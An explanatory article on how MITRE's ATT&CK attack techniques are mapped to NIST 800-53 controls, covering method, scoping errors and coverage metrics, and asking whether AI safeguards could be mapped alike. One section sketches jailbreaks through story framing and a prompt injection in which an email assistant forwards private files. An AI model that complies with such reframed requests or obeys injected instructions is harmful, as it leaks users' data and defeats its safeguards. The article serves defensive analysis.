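# Mapping attack techniques to security controls, and whether AI misuse and jailbreaks can be mapped the same way

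## Attack techniques, security controls and the table that links them

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries in one catalogue to those in another. Computer security has many of them, because an organisation often has to meet several sets of requirements at once and wants to know where they overlap. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), part of the non-profit research company MITRE, manually built a crosswalk between two different kinds of catalogue. MITRE ATT&CK lists what attackers do when they break into computer systems, while Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the protections an organisation should have.

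The design should appeal to anyone who has a list of attacks and a list of defences. That includes AI developers, who have a growing number of measures against people who try to jailbreak their models or simply use them to do harm.

### How ATT&CK describes an attack

One attack technique is stealing passwords from a Windows computer. After a user logs on, Windows keeps credentials in the memory of a process called the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service (LSASS). An intruder who already has administrator rights can copy that memory and use the credentials to log on elsewhere.

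MITRE classifies this behaviour at several levels. The tactic is the attacker's goal, here Credential Access. The technique is the means of reaching it, OS Credential Dumping (T1003), which MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017) describes for Linux, Windows and macOS. LSASS Memory (T1003.001) is a sub-technique, a narrower form that exists only on Windows. Procedures are the particular ways known attackers have done it. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), the entry for the sub-technique, lists nearly eighty examples. In one, the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, the Sandworm Team used the password-extraction tool Mimikatz to capture legitimate credentials.

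The same entry lists seven mitigations, which are classes of defence that can prevent the technique from working. One is Credential Access Protection, M1043. For LSASS Memory, this means using Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates the stored secrets. MITRE adds that Credential Guard is off by default, needs particular hardware, and does not stop every form of dumping. The measures under a mitigation depend on the technique. MITRE's *Credential Access Protection* (2019) also covers attackers who modify the system image of a network device, and in that case MITRE advises encrypting the passwords stored on the device.

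Each sub-technique has exactly one parent technique, a rule MITRE adopted to keep the catalogue maintainable, but a procedure can span several techniques. For example, an attacker who uses a scripting tool to inject code into LSASS and read its memory has performed three catalogued behaviours.

ATT&CK began in 2013 as an aid for exercises on MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. MITRE published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates version 20 to October 13, 2026. That version's Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary corporate networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own, smaller matrices.

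Entries are supposed to rest on observed attacks, but MITRE applies this rule flexibly. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) wrote in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the activity comes "largely" from public reports on advanced persistent threat groups, meaning skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. MITRE also includes techniques from offensive research if attackers are likely to adopt them, and it weighs circumstantial evidence from unpublicized incidents because victims do not report the vast majority of what they discover. The rule excludes theoretical attacks that nobody is likely to use.

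A second choice, the level of detail, matters even more for a crosswalk. Strom and colleagues deliberately placed ATT&CK at a middle level, between models of the attack lifecycle and databases of exploits. Lifecycle models, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, are too coarse to show a defender which action to block. Exploits are each tied to a flaw in a particular piece of software, and there are far too many to plan around one by one. A technique at the middle level recurs across many attackers, yet it is specific enough that a known kind of defence applies to it. By 2020 some techniques had become very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour, and MITRE introduced sub-techniques largely to even them out.

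### How NIST 800-53 describes a defence

The other catalogue lists controls, which are numbered protective requirements. AC-3, access enforcement, is a typical one. It requires a system to enforce the permissions the organisation has approved for access to its information and resources. This covers access by users, and by processes acting for them, to devices, files, records and domains, according to the explanatory text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-3*.

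AC-3 belongs to the Access Control family, one of 20 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Some families are technical, such as System and Communications Protection, while others concern people and paperwork, such as Personnel Security or Planning. Many controls have enhancements, which add to the basic requirement. For example, AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two people to approve actions that the organisation specifies. AC-3 has thirteen enhancements in force, and an organisation can adopt the control without most of them.

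The blanks are typical of the catalogue. NIST wrote it for organisations of all kinds, so it states each requirement and leaves much of the detail to the reader. The current version is Revision 5, published in September 2020. A minor release in August 2025 added one control and two enhancements.

### Why the two catalogues need a table

The catalogue of attack techniques describes what attackers do, the catalogue of controls describes what organisations must have, and neither refers to entries in the other. AC-3 does not mention LSASS, Mimikatz or any attacker, and MITRE's entry for LSASS Memory (T1003.001) contains no control numbers. A compliance officer who has put AC-3 in place therefore cannot look up which attacks it hinders, and an analyst who learns that a group steals passwords from memory cannot look up which controls to check.

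The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) explained in *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* that it undertook the project because large control frameworks "do not relate to actionable TTPs in ATT&CK" (TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures). Any organisation could work out the connections for itself, but without a shared table each would have to repeat the same work.

CTID built the first table with three partners: AttackIQ, which sells software that tests defences by simulating attacks; the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security guidance; and the bank JPMorgan Chase. AttackIQ (2020) announced the table's release on December 15, 2020, along with a product feature that used the table. It held over 6,300 links, by MITRE's count, and anyone could download it for free.

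Each entry in this table links one technique to one control, meaning that the control may prevent the technique from succeeding. The analysts used ATT&CK's mitigations to connect techniques with controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 MAPPING SCOPE* excludes controls that can only monitor an attacker, and it does not map control enhancements separately. AC-3 can therefore be linked to password theft, but dual authorisation, an enhancement of AC-3, cannot have its own link.

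### What a link in a crosswalk can mean

"May prevent" is an unusual relationship for a crosswalk to record. Most security crosswalks link one list of requirements to another, and many don't specify how the linked items are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) starts from this problem. If a standard's control on identity governance is linked to AC-2, NIST's control on account management, the link alone doesn't show whether the two are equivalent, whether one is part of the other or a prerequisite for it, or whether they merely overlap. The user has to go back and read both documents to find out.

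One proposed remedy comes from set theory. An entry can be equal to another, a subset of it or a superset of it; the two can intersect, each with something the other lacks; or they can be unrelated. The mapper also has to state whether the comparison is based on the entries' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out, because this can change which relationship applies. For example, two NIST frameworks have almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences intersect when compared by wording but are equal when compared by meaning, provided the two words mean the same thing in their documents.

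Set relations work well for comparing lists of the same kind, such as two versions of one standard. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping* (2024) uses them to compare 800-53 with another published list of controls. NIST's requirement to disable expired or idle accounts is equal to one on the other list. AC-3 only intersects with its closest matches, and NIST's requirement for dynamic privilege management has no counterpart. A reader who already meets one list can see where the other requires more.

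The same organisation later tried set relations on attack techniques, where they stop being informative. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) MITRE ATTCK* (2026) links LSASS Memory to eighteen of its controls, including access enforcement, anti-malware software and separation of duties. Every link is labelled "intersects with" and has a strength of 3, so neither value helps a reader choose among the controls. The label is also hard to interpret. The stated basis is "functional", which in NIST's scheme means comparing the results of carrying out the two entries. Enforcing access rules is meant to stop password theft, so the results of the two are hardly similar.

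Scarfone and colleagues describe a second family of relations that comes closer. One entry can support another as an example of how to achieve it, as an integral part of it, or as a precondition for it. This works well between a product feature and the requirement it helps to meet. It does not fit an attack such as password theft, because defenders are not trying to achieve the attack. The remaining option, "contrary", is for entries whose contents contradict each other. None of the ready-made relations means "may prevent". Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that someone studying the risks of a particular technology cannot use these relations to map its components to threats and countermeasures. They allow custom relations for such cases, and CTID's link, which is older than their report, is in effect one.

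The link between an attack technique and a control is weak and rests on expert judgement. NIST warns users of its own crosswalks that the analysis behind them "can be subjective" and that they should not assume equivalence from a table. The warning applies even more to a claim that a control prevents an attack. Analysts can compare two sentences by reading them, but whether a control stops an attack also depends on how an organisation has set it up. An organisation that has Credential Guard in its version of Windows but has never switched it on, for example, gets no protection from it.

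### Three threats that involve AI models

On the AI side, the word "attack" covers at least three different situations, and a table would have to treat them differently.

Misuse is the use of an AI model by a person to cause harm, and it doesn't require tricking the model. A fraudster can ask a model to translate a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, which honest bookkeepers do every day and the model has no reason to refuse. The harm comes when the fraudster sends the translation to people who owe nothing. Some misuse can already be described in ATT&CK's terms. ATT&CK version 20 includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its new campaigns, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) places cases from a year of investigations at the AI company Anthropic on the ATT&CK matrix.

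A jailbreak is input that gets a model to comply with a request that its safety measures should have made it refuse. The attacker is the model's own user, who is trying to get past the refusal. For example, a user who has been refused help with a weapon might present the same request as part of a story, and the model then gives the help it had withheld. Jailbreaks are often a step towards misuse, though people also perform them for research or for fun.

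Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that divert it from what its legitimate user or operator wants. The attacker is usually a third party. For example, an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, one message contains an instruction to forward private files, and the assistant does so. The employee is the victim. Of the three, prompt injection is the closest to a conventional intrusion, because an outsider is attacking a system whose owner wants to defend it. Security specialists have begun to handle it with their usual tools. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has written scenarios for rehearsing prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, as part of its work on ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems.

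The three can occur together, since injected text may contain a jailbreak. But they call for different safeguards, which are any measures an AI developer or deployer uses against misuse. Training a model to refuse may stop the request about the weapon. It will do little about the invoice, because the only clues lie outside the request, perhaps in the account's history. For the email, limiting what the assistant may do with private files could matter more than refusal training.

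CTID could fill in its table because the attack techniques in it stay much the same from one attacker to the next, NIST had already numbered and worded the controls, and experts were willing to judge whether a given control may prevent a given technique. Can jailbreaks and other AI misuse be listed, matched to safeguards and kept up to date in the same way, and would defenders learn anything true from a link in such a table?

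## How a technique is matched to a control

CTID's analysts use ATT&CK's mitigations to match techniques to controls. For instance, MITRE has already decided that Credential Access Protection (M1043) can prevent OS Credential Dumping (T1003), so the analyst only has to work out which NIST controls provide that kind of protection. This is easier than comparing a control directly with an attack, because mitigations and controls both describe defences.

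Much of the table therefore depends on MITRE's earlier judgements. If MITRE has assigned no mitigation to a technique, the method cannot match that technique to a control.

### From a mitigation to six controls

The analysts follow four steps for each mitigation. They first read the mitigation to learn which protective ideas and kinds of tool it covers. MITRE's current entry for M1043 lists five measures: restricting access to the files where Windows keeps passwords, turning on Credential Guard, watching for known password-stealing tools, stopping Windows from caching old logins, and turning on protections for start-up and memory. The analysts don't choose any controls at this stage. They finish it with a rough idea of what to look for and MITRE's list of the ten techniques and sub-techniques to which M1043 applies.

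The second step is to study each of those ten separately. The analyst reads what the attacker wants and how the attacker gets it, and notes the platforms, settings and tools involved. The analyst also reviews each sub-technique separately, because small differences can change which controls apply. For LSASS Memory, M1043 means Credential Guard, a Windows feature. M1043 also covers the theft of Kerberos tickets, which let a user reach network services without retyping a password, but there MITRE recommends SELinux, which restricts the files each program can access on Linux. Both measures protect credentials, but an organisation would set them up differently and on different machines.

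CTID published its method with a worked example on T1003 and its sub-technique LSASS Memory (T1003.001). MITRE does not apply M1043 to any of T1003's seven other sub-techniques, so their controls have to come from other mitigations.

In the third step, the analyst considers whether each control in NIST's catalogue serves the purpose of the mitigation and is relevant to this technique. In the example, the analyst first identifies four families and then six controls within them: access enforcement (AC-3), information flow enforcement (AC-4), baseline configuration (CM-2), configuration settings (CM-6), vulnerability scanning (RA-5) and system monitoring (SI-4).

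CTID doesn't give a reason for each of the six, but most are easy to reconstruct. Credential Guard is off until someone turns it on, so an organisation needs a standard configuration that includes it (CM-2) and a requirement that machines keep the setting (CM-6). AC-3 requires the system to enforce who may open its credential stores, and AC-4 limits where the information in them can go. RA-5 is less direct, but a scan could find machines that lack Credential Guard. FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment (RA)*, published by the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces NIST's current text. It shows that RA-5 covers improper configurations as well as software flaws, and that the organisation has to fix what it finds. Monitoring under SI-4 might alert someone that an intruder is running Mimikatz, though the passwords may already have been stolen.

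The fourth step is to check the candidates against CTID's rules on scope, drop any that fail, and record the rest. All six candidates in the example pass. CTID links each one to both the technique and the sub-technique, which makes twelve links. Each link records that the control matches, without rating its effectiveness.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1003 OS Credential Dumping* links the technique to 21 controls, including account management, least privilege, process isolation and system backup. This published list is probably longer than the example's because it combines the results for all the mitigations, while the example follows only one. No sub-technique of T1003 has more than 19 links there, even counting links to Microsoft Azure features, so the analysts did not simply copy the parent's controls to its sub-techniques.

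However, RA-5, one of the controls in the example, is not among the 21. Nor is it among the 21 that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1003 OS Credential Dumping Mappings* lists for version 9 of ATT&CK. The notes column is blank for all of these links. The analysts may have decided on reflection that scanning does too little against credential dumping, or they may have left RA-5 out by accident.

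### What the analysts leave out

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) limited the table to technical and operational controls, because these are what ATT&CK's mitigations describe. It therefore excluded controls that consist of policies and procedures, along with other non-technical measures. Each family in NIST's catalogue opens with a policy and procedures control, such as SI-1, which requires an organisation to write a policy on system and information integrity, distribute it and keep it up to date. In CTID's examples, backing up data counts as a mitigation, but writing a backup policy or putting a system in a locked room does not.

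CTID also excludes controls that only monitor an attacker, such as IR-5 (incident monitoring), which records incidents but does not stop them. It includes vulnerability scanning, which can lead an organisation to patch or remove weak software before anyone exploits it. The analysts also ignore deterrence, the chance that attackers who think someone is watching will hold back or change their methods.

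Applying CTID's rule to AI misuse would leave out some useful safeguards. The only clues to the invoice fraud may be in account histories, but a safeguard that reads them is a form of monitoring, so the rule would exclude it from the table unless it also led someone to act in time.

Control enhancements don't get links of their own. CTID gives no reason for this rule, but an obvious one is the number of entries that would need mapping. The System and Information Integrity family alone has 102 controls and enhancements, according to FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*. The rule makes the mappings somewhat less precise, since the part of a control that blocks an attack is sometimes in an enhancement.

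CTID excludes techniques for which ATT&CK's only mitigation is "Pre-compromise". These techniques are used before a break-in, when attackers research a target or acquire the servers and accounts they will need. For example, an attacker who reads about a company's staff on public websites doesn't touch the company's systems, so controls on those systems can't detect or block the research.

CTID also left out techniques against network devices such as routers and switches. MITRE had added these techniques to ATT&CK on October 27, 2020, seven weeks before the first table came out. Five of the ten techniques and sub-techniques under M1043, the mitigation in the worked example, concern network devices, so under this rule the analyst would skip half the list.

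CTID applied the rules to whole families of controls first, with these results:

| Control families | In scope? | CTID's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access Control (AC); Identification and Authentication (IA) | Yes | They control who can use systems, accounts and information |
| Configuration Management (CM) | Yes | It keeps systems securely configured |
| System and Communications Protection (SC); System and Information Integrity (SI); Media Protection (MP) | Yes | They separate and protect systems, software, information and storage media |
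| Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA); Risk Assessment (RA) | Yes | They assess security and manage vulnerabilities at the level of the system |
| System and Services Acquisition (SA); Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) | Yes | They include security testing during development and in the supply chain |
| Contingency Planning (CP) | Yes | It protects information at the level of the system |
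| Audit and Accountability (AU); Incident Response (IR) | No | They detect attacks and do not mitigate specific threats |
| Awareness and Training (AT) | No | It provides general training |
| Maintenance (MA); Personnel Security (PS); Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency (PT) | No | They are procedural |
| Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) | No | It concerns physical space |
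| Planning (PL); Program Management (PM) | No | They concern high-level plans and organisation-wide programmes |

The number of links varies widely among the control families in scope. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense counts 4,191 links in the table that maps Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue to ATT&CK 8.2. Access Control accounts for 1,075 of them and Configuration Management for 946. The Configuration Management links come from only eight controls, an average of about 118 each. Media Protection has five links, all from one control.

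The total is well below the 6,300 links that MITRE announced in 2020. CTID had since removed some links, but it is unclear from MITRE's announcement whether the 6,300 covered one revision of NIST's catalogue or two.

### Links that do not fit the rules

SI-4 is the clearest exception. NIST's text, as FedRAMP reproduces it, requires an organisation to detect attacks and unauthorised connections, analyse what it detects, adjust monitoring as the risk changes, obtain legal advice on monitoring, and pass information to the right people. It doesn't require the organisation to block anything. Automated response to suspicious events is an enhancement, SI-4(7), and CTID doesn't map enhancements. SI-4 should therefore be excluded for the same reason as IR-5, but it appears in both the worked example and the published entry for T1003. The published entry also includes CA-7, continuous monitoring.

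Mapping T1003 to SI-4 is defensible. MITRE's entry for M1043 recommends watching for tools such as Mimikatz and blocking them, so an analyst who follows the mitigation closely will look for a monitoring control. CTID also excludes only controls that do nothing but monitor, and an organisation that spots an attack early may be able to interrupt it. But the same could be true of incident monitoring, which CTID rejected. The case for RA-5 is stronger than for either, because its text requires the organisation to repair what it finds, so it is odd that CTID kept SI-4 and removed RA-5.

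More likely, CTID sorted the controls by family. It excluded the Audit and Accountability family because those controls detect attacks, but it included System and Information Integrity, which contains SI-4. The stated reason for including CA-7's family even mentions monitoring. A defender who reads the entry for T1003 as a list of controls that prevent password theft will count at least two that mainly detect it.

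Planning is a different kind of exception. CTID ruled the family out, but the Revision 5 table for ATT&CK 8.2 shows two links from one Planning control. According to FedRAMP's *Planning (PL)*, the family requires organisations to write security plans, set rules of behaviour for users, describe the security architecture and choose a baseline set of controls. None of these documents and decisions stops an attack by itself. Two links out of 4,191 will not mislead many people, but they contradict CTID's written rule, and CTID doesn't explain them.

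CTID's rules also contain an error. In explaining that vulnerability scanning is in scope, CTID numbers the control RA-4 instead of RA-5. The current Risk Assessment family has no RA-4. The error was in the documentation for the July 2021 release and was still there in January 2026. It changes no links, but it is in the only example that shows the boundary between monitoring and mitigation.

Earlier releases had more mistakes. According to its release notes, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) removed erroneous links to control enhancements in version 1.1 and duplicates in version 1.2. In version 1.3, it removed links to policy controls and dealt with controls that NIST had withdrawn. The links to enhancements and policy controls had broken the analysts' own scoping rules. CTID later revised some links in response to users' comments.

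Errors like these are to be expected when people enter thousands of links in spreadsheets. A short script can find most of them by checking whether a control number exists, belongs to an excluded family, or is an enhancement, and whether a link appears twice. SI-4 would pass all of these checks. Someone has to read the control to decide whether it prevents an attack or only reveals one, and two careful analysts might disagree.

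The blank notes column is a bigger problem than the slips. Without a written reason, a reader can't tell whether SI-4 was included, or RA-5 left out, by oversight or as a deliberate exception to the rule. Anyone building a similar table for AI safeguards would have to decide many similar borderline cases, and a sentence explaining each decision would let others check it.

### Starting from the control

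For commercial products, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) works in the opposite direction, from security features to attack techniques. Its *Mapping Methodology* applies to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to Microsoft 365, and to Intel's vPro technology for business computers. The analyst lists the platform's security features, reads the documentation on each, searches the ATT&CK matrix for techniques the feature can counter, scores its effectiveness, and enters the result in the table. These five steps don't include a review of ATT&CK's mitigations.

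This order suits products because a feature is a specific piece of software with documented behaviour, whereas very different systems can all satisfy AC-3. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) therefore gives much more specific notes on Azure than anything in the NIST table. For example, it links Azure's alerts for Windows machines to T1003, credential dumping, but notes that they depend on recognising particular tools, such as sqldumper.exe. Another Azure feature watches for changes to files and the Windows registry. CTID rates its coverage of T1003 as minimal because most credential dumping changes neither.

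The product tables also handle monitoring better. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Methodology Overview*, the analysts record whether a cloud feature protects against a technique, detects it or responds to it, so they can list a monitoring feature as detection. In the NIST table, they had to either drop the monitoring control SI-4 or list it as protection.

Amazon Inspector, which checks machines for weak settings, shows the difference. It does roughly the job that RA-5 describes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense links it to T1003 because it can check whether a Linux machine restricts access to system directories, but notes that the tool only reports on such settings and does not protect anything.

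Analysts who start from the control examine every feature, but they can easily overlook a technique because they have to notice for themselves which of several hundred each feature affects. If they start from a mitigation, they can work through MITRE's list of techniques for it. However, an AI developer with no list of mitigations could still start from its safeguards, using only an inventory of them and a catalogue of techniques.

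### The Cloud Controls Matrix

CTID has also applied its method to the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a list of security requirements for companies that provide or use cloud services. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintains the CCM. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors* (Skoutaris, 2026), the Alliance wanted a link to ATT&CK because security teams often struggled to show which attacks their CCM controls addressed, and they risked putting controls in place that left real threats uncovered. The Alliance plans to build the mapping into the CCM and its security questionnaire. MITRE (2026) announced the mapping on January 28, 2026. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet also took part in the project.

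Bergeron and Bah (2026), in *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK*, say they followed CTID's established method, again in four steps but in a different order. The analysts first selected the CCM controls in scope, then examined each one alongside ATT&CK's mitigations and techniques. They started from the control, as CTID does with products, but still used mitigations to link controls to techniques.

For example, the CCM's guidance for AIS-05, automated application security testing, tells organisations to scan for passwords and keys left in program code, check third-party libraries for known flaws, and test whether attackers can inject commands or hijack a user's session. Bergeron and Bah link the control to as many as 20 techniques and sub-techniques. One is Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001), in which an attacker tampers with software that other programs rely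 on. AIS-05 was easier to map than AC-3 because its guidance already names the attacks.

The project is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on how NIST writes its controls, but much weaker evidence that it would work with a different catalogue of attacks. The project still used ATT&CK and its mitigations, and the same organisation did the work. An AI version would need new techniques and new controls, and something to link them as the mitigations do.

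*The CSA CCM Mapping Scope*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), keeps the rules on scope almost unchanged. It excludes four of the CCM's 17 domains, which are the equivalent of NIST's families. Within the other domains, CTID often included some controls and excluded others. In Logging and Monitoring, for instance, it kept the controls that protect logs and dropped those that only monitor, a distinction it had failed to make with SI-4.

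The results still depend on how a catalogue groups and words its requirements. CTID excluded the CCM's domain on Change Control and Configuration Management because it found only policies and procedures there. NIST's Configuration Management family, by contrast, provides more than a fifth of the links in the Revision 5 table. An organisation could do much the same work under either catalogue, yet that work could be well represented in one table and absent from the other.

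Some errors also recur. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) marks the Human Resources domain as in scope, then explains that the domain's controls are not applicable because they consist of policy and procedure. Yet its published table has 11 links from one Human Resources control. Bergeron and Bah report more than 200 in-scope controls across 17 domains and more than 900 links, but CTID's table has 57 controls in 13 domains and 792 links. The whole CCM has 17 domains, so their count of controls probably covers the whole catalogue. That would not explain why they report over 100 more links than the table has.

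The main improvement is that CTID now gives a written reason for its links. Some are informative. The reasons for STA-10, supply chain risk management, vary by attack. Signed code makes it harder to plant a malicious system image, while dividing up a network limits how far an intruder can spread through compromised software. For IAM-16, authorisation mechanisms, the analysts pasted the same two sentences beside dozens of techniques, including defacing a website, hijacking computing power and clearing mailbox data. They wrote that the control requires formal approval and technical checks before anyone gets access, but didn't explain how that would stop any of those attacks.

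## What the finished table can and cannot tell a defender

The NIST table gives a defender the analysts' conclusions without their reasoning. It is in effect a grid of techniques and controls, with a yes or no in each cell. A defender can use it to look up the controls for a single technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Use Cases* also suggests starting from a group or a piece of malware in ATT&CK and finding the controls for all of its techniques.

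Treating the number of yeses in such a grid as a measure of security is much harder to justify, though the format also encourages it.

### Coverage and redundancy

The usual counts are easiest to see on a small table.

| | Control A | Control B | Control C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | yes | no | no |
| Technique 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Technique 3 | no | yes | yes |

Coverage is the share of techniques that have at least one linked control:

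Coverage = techniques with at least one linked control ÷ all techniques

Together, the three controls cover all three techniques, or 100%. An organisation with only Control B would cover two of the three, or 67%. Counting down the columns gives the number of techniques each control covers, which is two for A, two for B and one for C.

Redundancy measures how many alternatives a control has. For each technique linked to the control, count the other controls linked to the same technique, then take the average:

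Redundancy of a control = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ÷ n

where n is the number of techniques linked to the control and aᵢ is the number of other controls linked to the i-th of them. Control A has no alternative for Technique 1 and one for Technique 2, so its redundancy is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. B and C both score 1. The organisation can therefore drop B or C without losing any coverage, though not both, while dropping A leaves Technique 1 uncovered.

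Because redundancy is an average, it can hide a single point of failure. Suppose a control is linked to ten techniques. Nine of them have twenty alternative controls each, and the tenth has none. The control's redundancy is 18, but removing it would leave the tenth technique uncovered.

### The counts for the real table

The small table and the redundancy formula come from *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022). Rahman and Williams applied the same counts to CTID's table for ATT&CK version 10, comparing 298 controls with 188 techniques. They did not count sub-techniques separately.

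The table listed at least one control for 135 of the 188 techniques (72%) and none for the other 53. Only 101 of the 298 controls were linked to any technique. Half of those 101 were linked to six techniques or fewer, while SI-4 (system monitoring) was linked to 120, CM-6 (configuration settings) to 111 and CM-2 (baseline configuration) to 97.

The table doesn't show that the other 197 controls cannot mitigate any technique, or that no existing control can mitigate the 53 techniques left without one, although Rahman and Williams conclude both. CTID's scoping rules excluded many links before the analysts looked for them. Incident response controls, for example, score close to zero because CTID excluded their family. Sixteen of the 53 techniques belong to Reconnaissance and Resource Development, the two tactics that come before a break-in, and CTID excluded most techniques of that kind.

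Another 19 belong to Discovery, in which an intruder looks around a system after getting in. These techniques probably lack controls because they are hard to block. Ordinary software constantly requests the Windows version number or a list of files, so a defender can't simply block such requests. A defender might still notice an unusual burst of them, but CTID does not count detection as a reason to link a control to a technique. A "no" in the table can therefore mean that nothing prevents the technique, that something could detect it, or that CTID never considered the question.

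The gaps include common techniques. Rahman and Williams also examined the techniques that ATT&CK lists for 669 attackers (125 groups and 544 pieces of malware). They found that 42% of these attackers looked up system information and 36% searched files and directories, and neither technique has a linked control. On average, about a quarter of an attacker's techniques had no linked control.

A yes in the table may mean only that a control helps detect a technique without blocking it. SI-4, the control with the most links, requires an organisation to detect attacks but not to block them. By this count, an organisation that adopted only SI-4 would cover 64% of the techniques but might not block any attacks. CA-7, continuous monitoring, has 84 links, and even IR-5, which CTID gives as its example of a control outside the scope, has one.

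Rahman and Williams scored the 101 controls on six measures to find out which ones an organisation should adopt first. A clustering algorithm then grouped controls with similar scores, producing one group of 20 high-scoring controls and another of the remaining 81. Together, the 20 address 134 of the 135 techniques that have any control. They include account management, least privilege, malware protection and fixing known flaws, and they make a sensible shortlist for an organisation starting from nothing.

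But fewer than 20 controls would be enough to reach all 135 techniques. SI-4 alone reaches 120, and each of the remaining 15 has at least one control, so a set of at most 16 controls would reach them all. The 81 controls outside the shortlist together reach 111 techniques. Because many different sets of controls reach a high figure, coverage does little to distinguish a well-chosen set from a poor one.

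### Why the number of links varies

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense still advertises over 6,300 mappings on its project page, but its Revision 5 table contains 4,191. The Center does not say which NIST revision or ATT&CK version the larger figure is based on, so readers cannot reconcile the two counts exactly.

CTID mapped both Revision 4 and Revision 5, and 6,300 may be the total for both. But if the Revision 5 table had about 4,200 links in 2020, that would leave only some 2,100 for Revision 4, which seems low for an earlier edition of the same catalogue. CTID also removed duplicates and errors after the first release, but those removals would have had to cut a third of the links to explain the gap alone. Both explanations could be partly right.

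Rahman and Williams report an average of 19 techniques for each of the 101 controls, or about 1,900 links, compared with CTID's 4,191. Most of the difference is probably due to sub-techniques. If a control is linked to a technique and four of its sub-techniques, CTID counts five links, while Rahman and Williams count one. CTID's count can therefore rise when MITRE splits a technique into several parts, even though no organisation is better protected.

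### Giving more weight to common techniques

Coverage gives a technique that hundreds of attackers use the same weight as one that hardly anyone uses. Rahman and Williams correct for this with a measure they call adversary technique coverage. For each attacker, they calculate the share of its techniques linked to the control, then average those shares over all attackers.

In their example, one control (here called D) is linked to Techniques 1 and 2, and another (E) to Techniques 3, 4 and 5.

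| Attacker | Techniques used | Share linked to D | Share linked to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Second | 3 and 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Third | 1 and 5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Average | | 62.5% | 37.5% |

E has links to more techniques, but D scores higher because three of the four attackers use Technique 1.

A simpler measure, adversary coverage, is the share of attackers who use at least one technique linked to the control. It is 75% for D and 50% for E. This measure can greatly overstate a control's reach. In the real table, SC-10, which requires a system to end idle network connections, is linked to only one technique, but that technique is so common that SC-10's adversary coverage is 43%. On average, SC-10 is linked to only 4% of an attacker's techniques. For SI-4, adversary coverage is 98% and the average share is 71%.

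The averages still give every attacker the same weight, so an obscure piece of malware counts as much as a busy criminal group. Rahman and Williams suggest that organisations include only the groups that attack their own industry, which would make the figure more useful. The averages also count blocking half of an attacker's techniques as half a defence, which is a harder problem to fix. Blocking those techniques stops the attack altogether if the attacker can't do without one of them, but it may achieve very little if the attacker has a substitute for each.

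They also propose a measure of risk, which multiplies the share of attackers who use a technique by its severity:

Severity = C × e^(−h/8)

C is the number of tactics whose techniques attackers combine with this one. The value h is the probability that an attacker who uses the technique does *not* combine it with a given tactic, averaged over the C tactics. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the exponential factor lies between 0.88 and 1, so severity is roughly C. A control's score is the sum of the risks of all the techniques linked to it.

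The nine controls with the highest risk scores are all among the ten with the most links. Rahman and Williams conclude that the plain number of techniques is their most important measure, because most of the others build on it. If CTID's analysts linked too many techniques to SI-4, it will score too high on all of these measures.

### What a yes leaves out

A link does not record how well the control works. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense states that a link means "at least partial" protection and that coverage does not mean complete protection. An invented example with two techniques shows how much this can matter:

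| | Organisation X | Organisation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | Linked control stops 10% of attempts | Linked control stops 90% of attempts |
| Technique 2 | Linked control stops 10% of attempts | No control |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |

If attackers use the two techniques equally often, X stops 10% of attempts and Y stops 45%, even though X has twice the coverage. But if attackers can choose which technique to use, they will use Technique 2 against Y and succeed every time, while X will still stop 10% of attempts. So a defender also needs to know how easily attackers can switch techniques.

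A link also doesn't show whether a control is enough by itself. In the real table, the technique with the most controls, 35, is Unsecured Credentials (T1552), in which attackers look for passwords left in files and other exposed places. The redundancy formula counts 34 alternatives to each of these controls, but Rahman and Williams also suggest that a long list may mean an organisation needs several controls together. If two controls only work as a pair, each has a redundancy of 1, even though losing either one would leave the organisation unprotected against the technique. A high redundancy score may therefore mean that a defender has many spare controls or that the defender needs many controls to work together.

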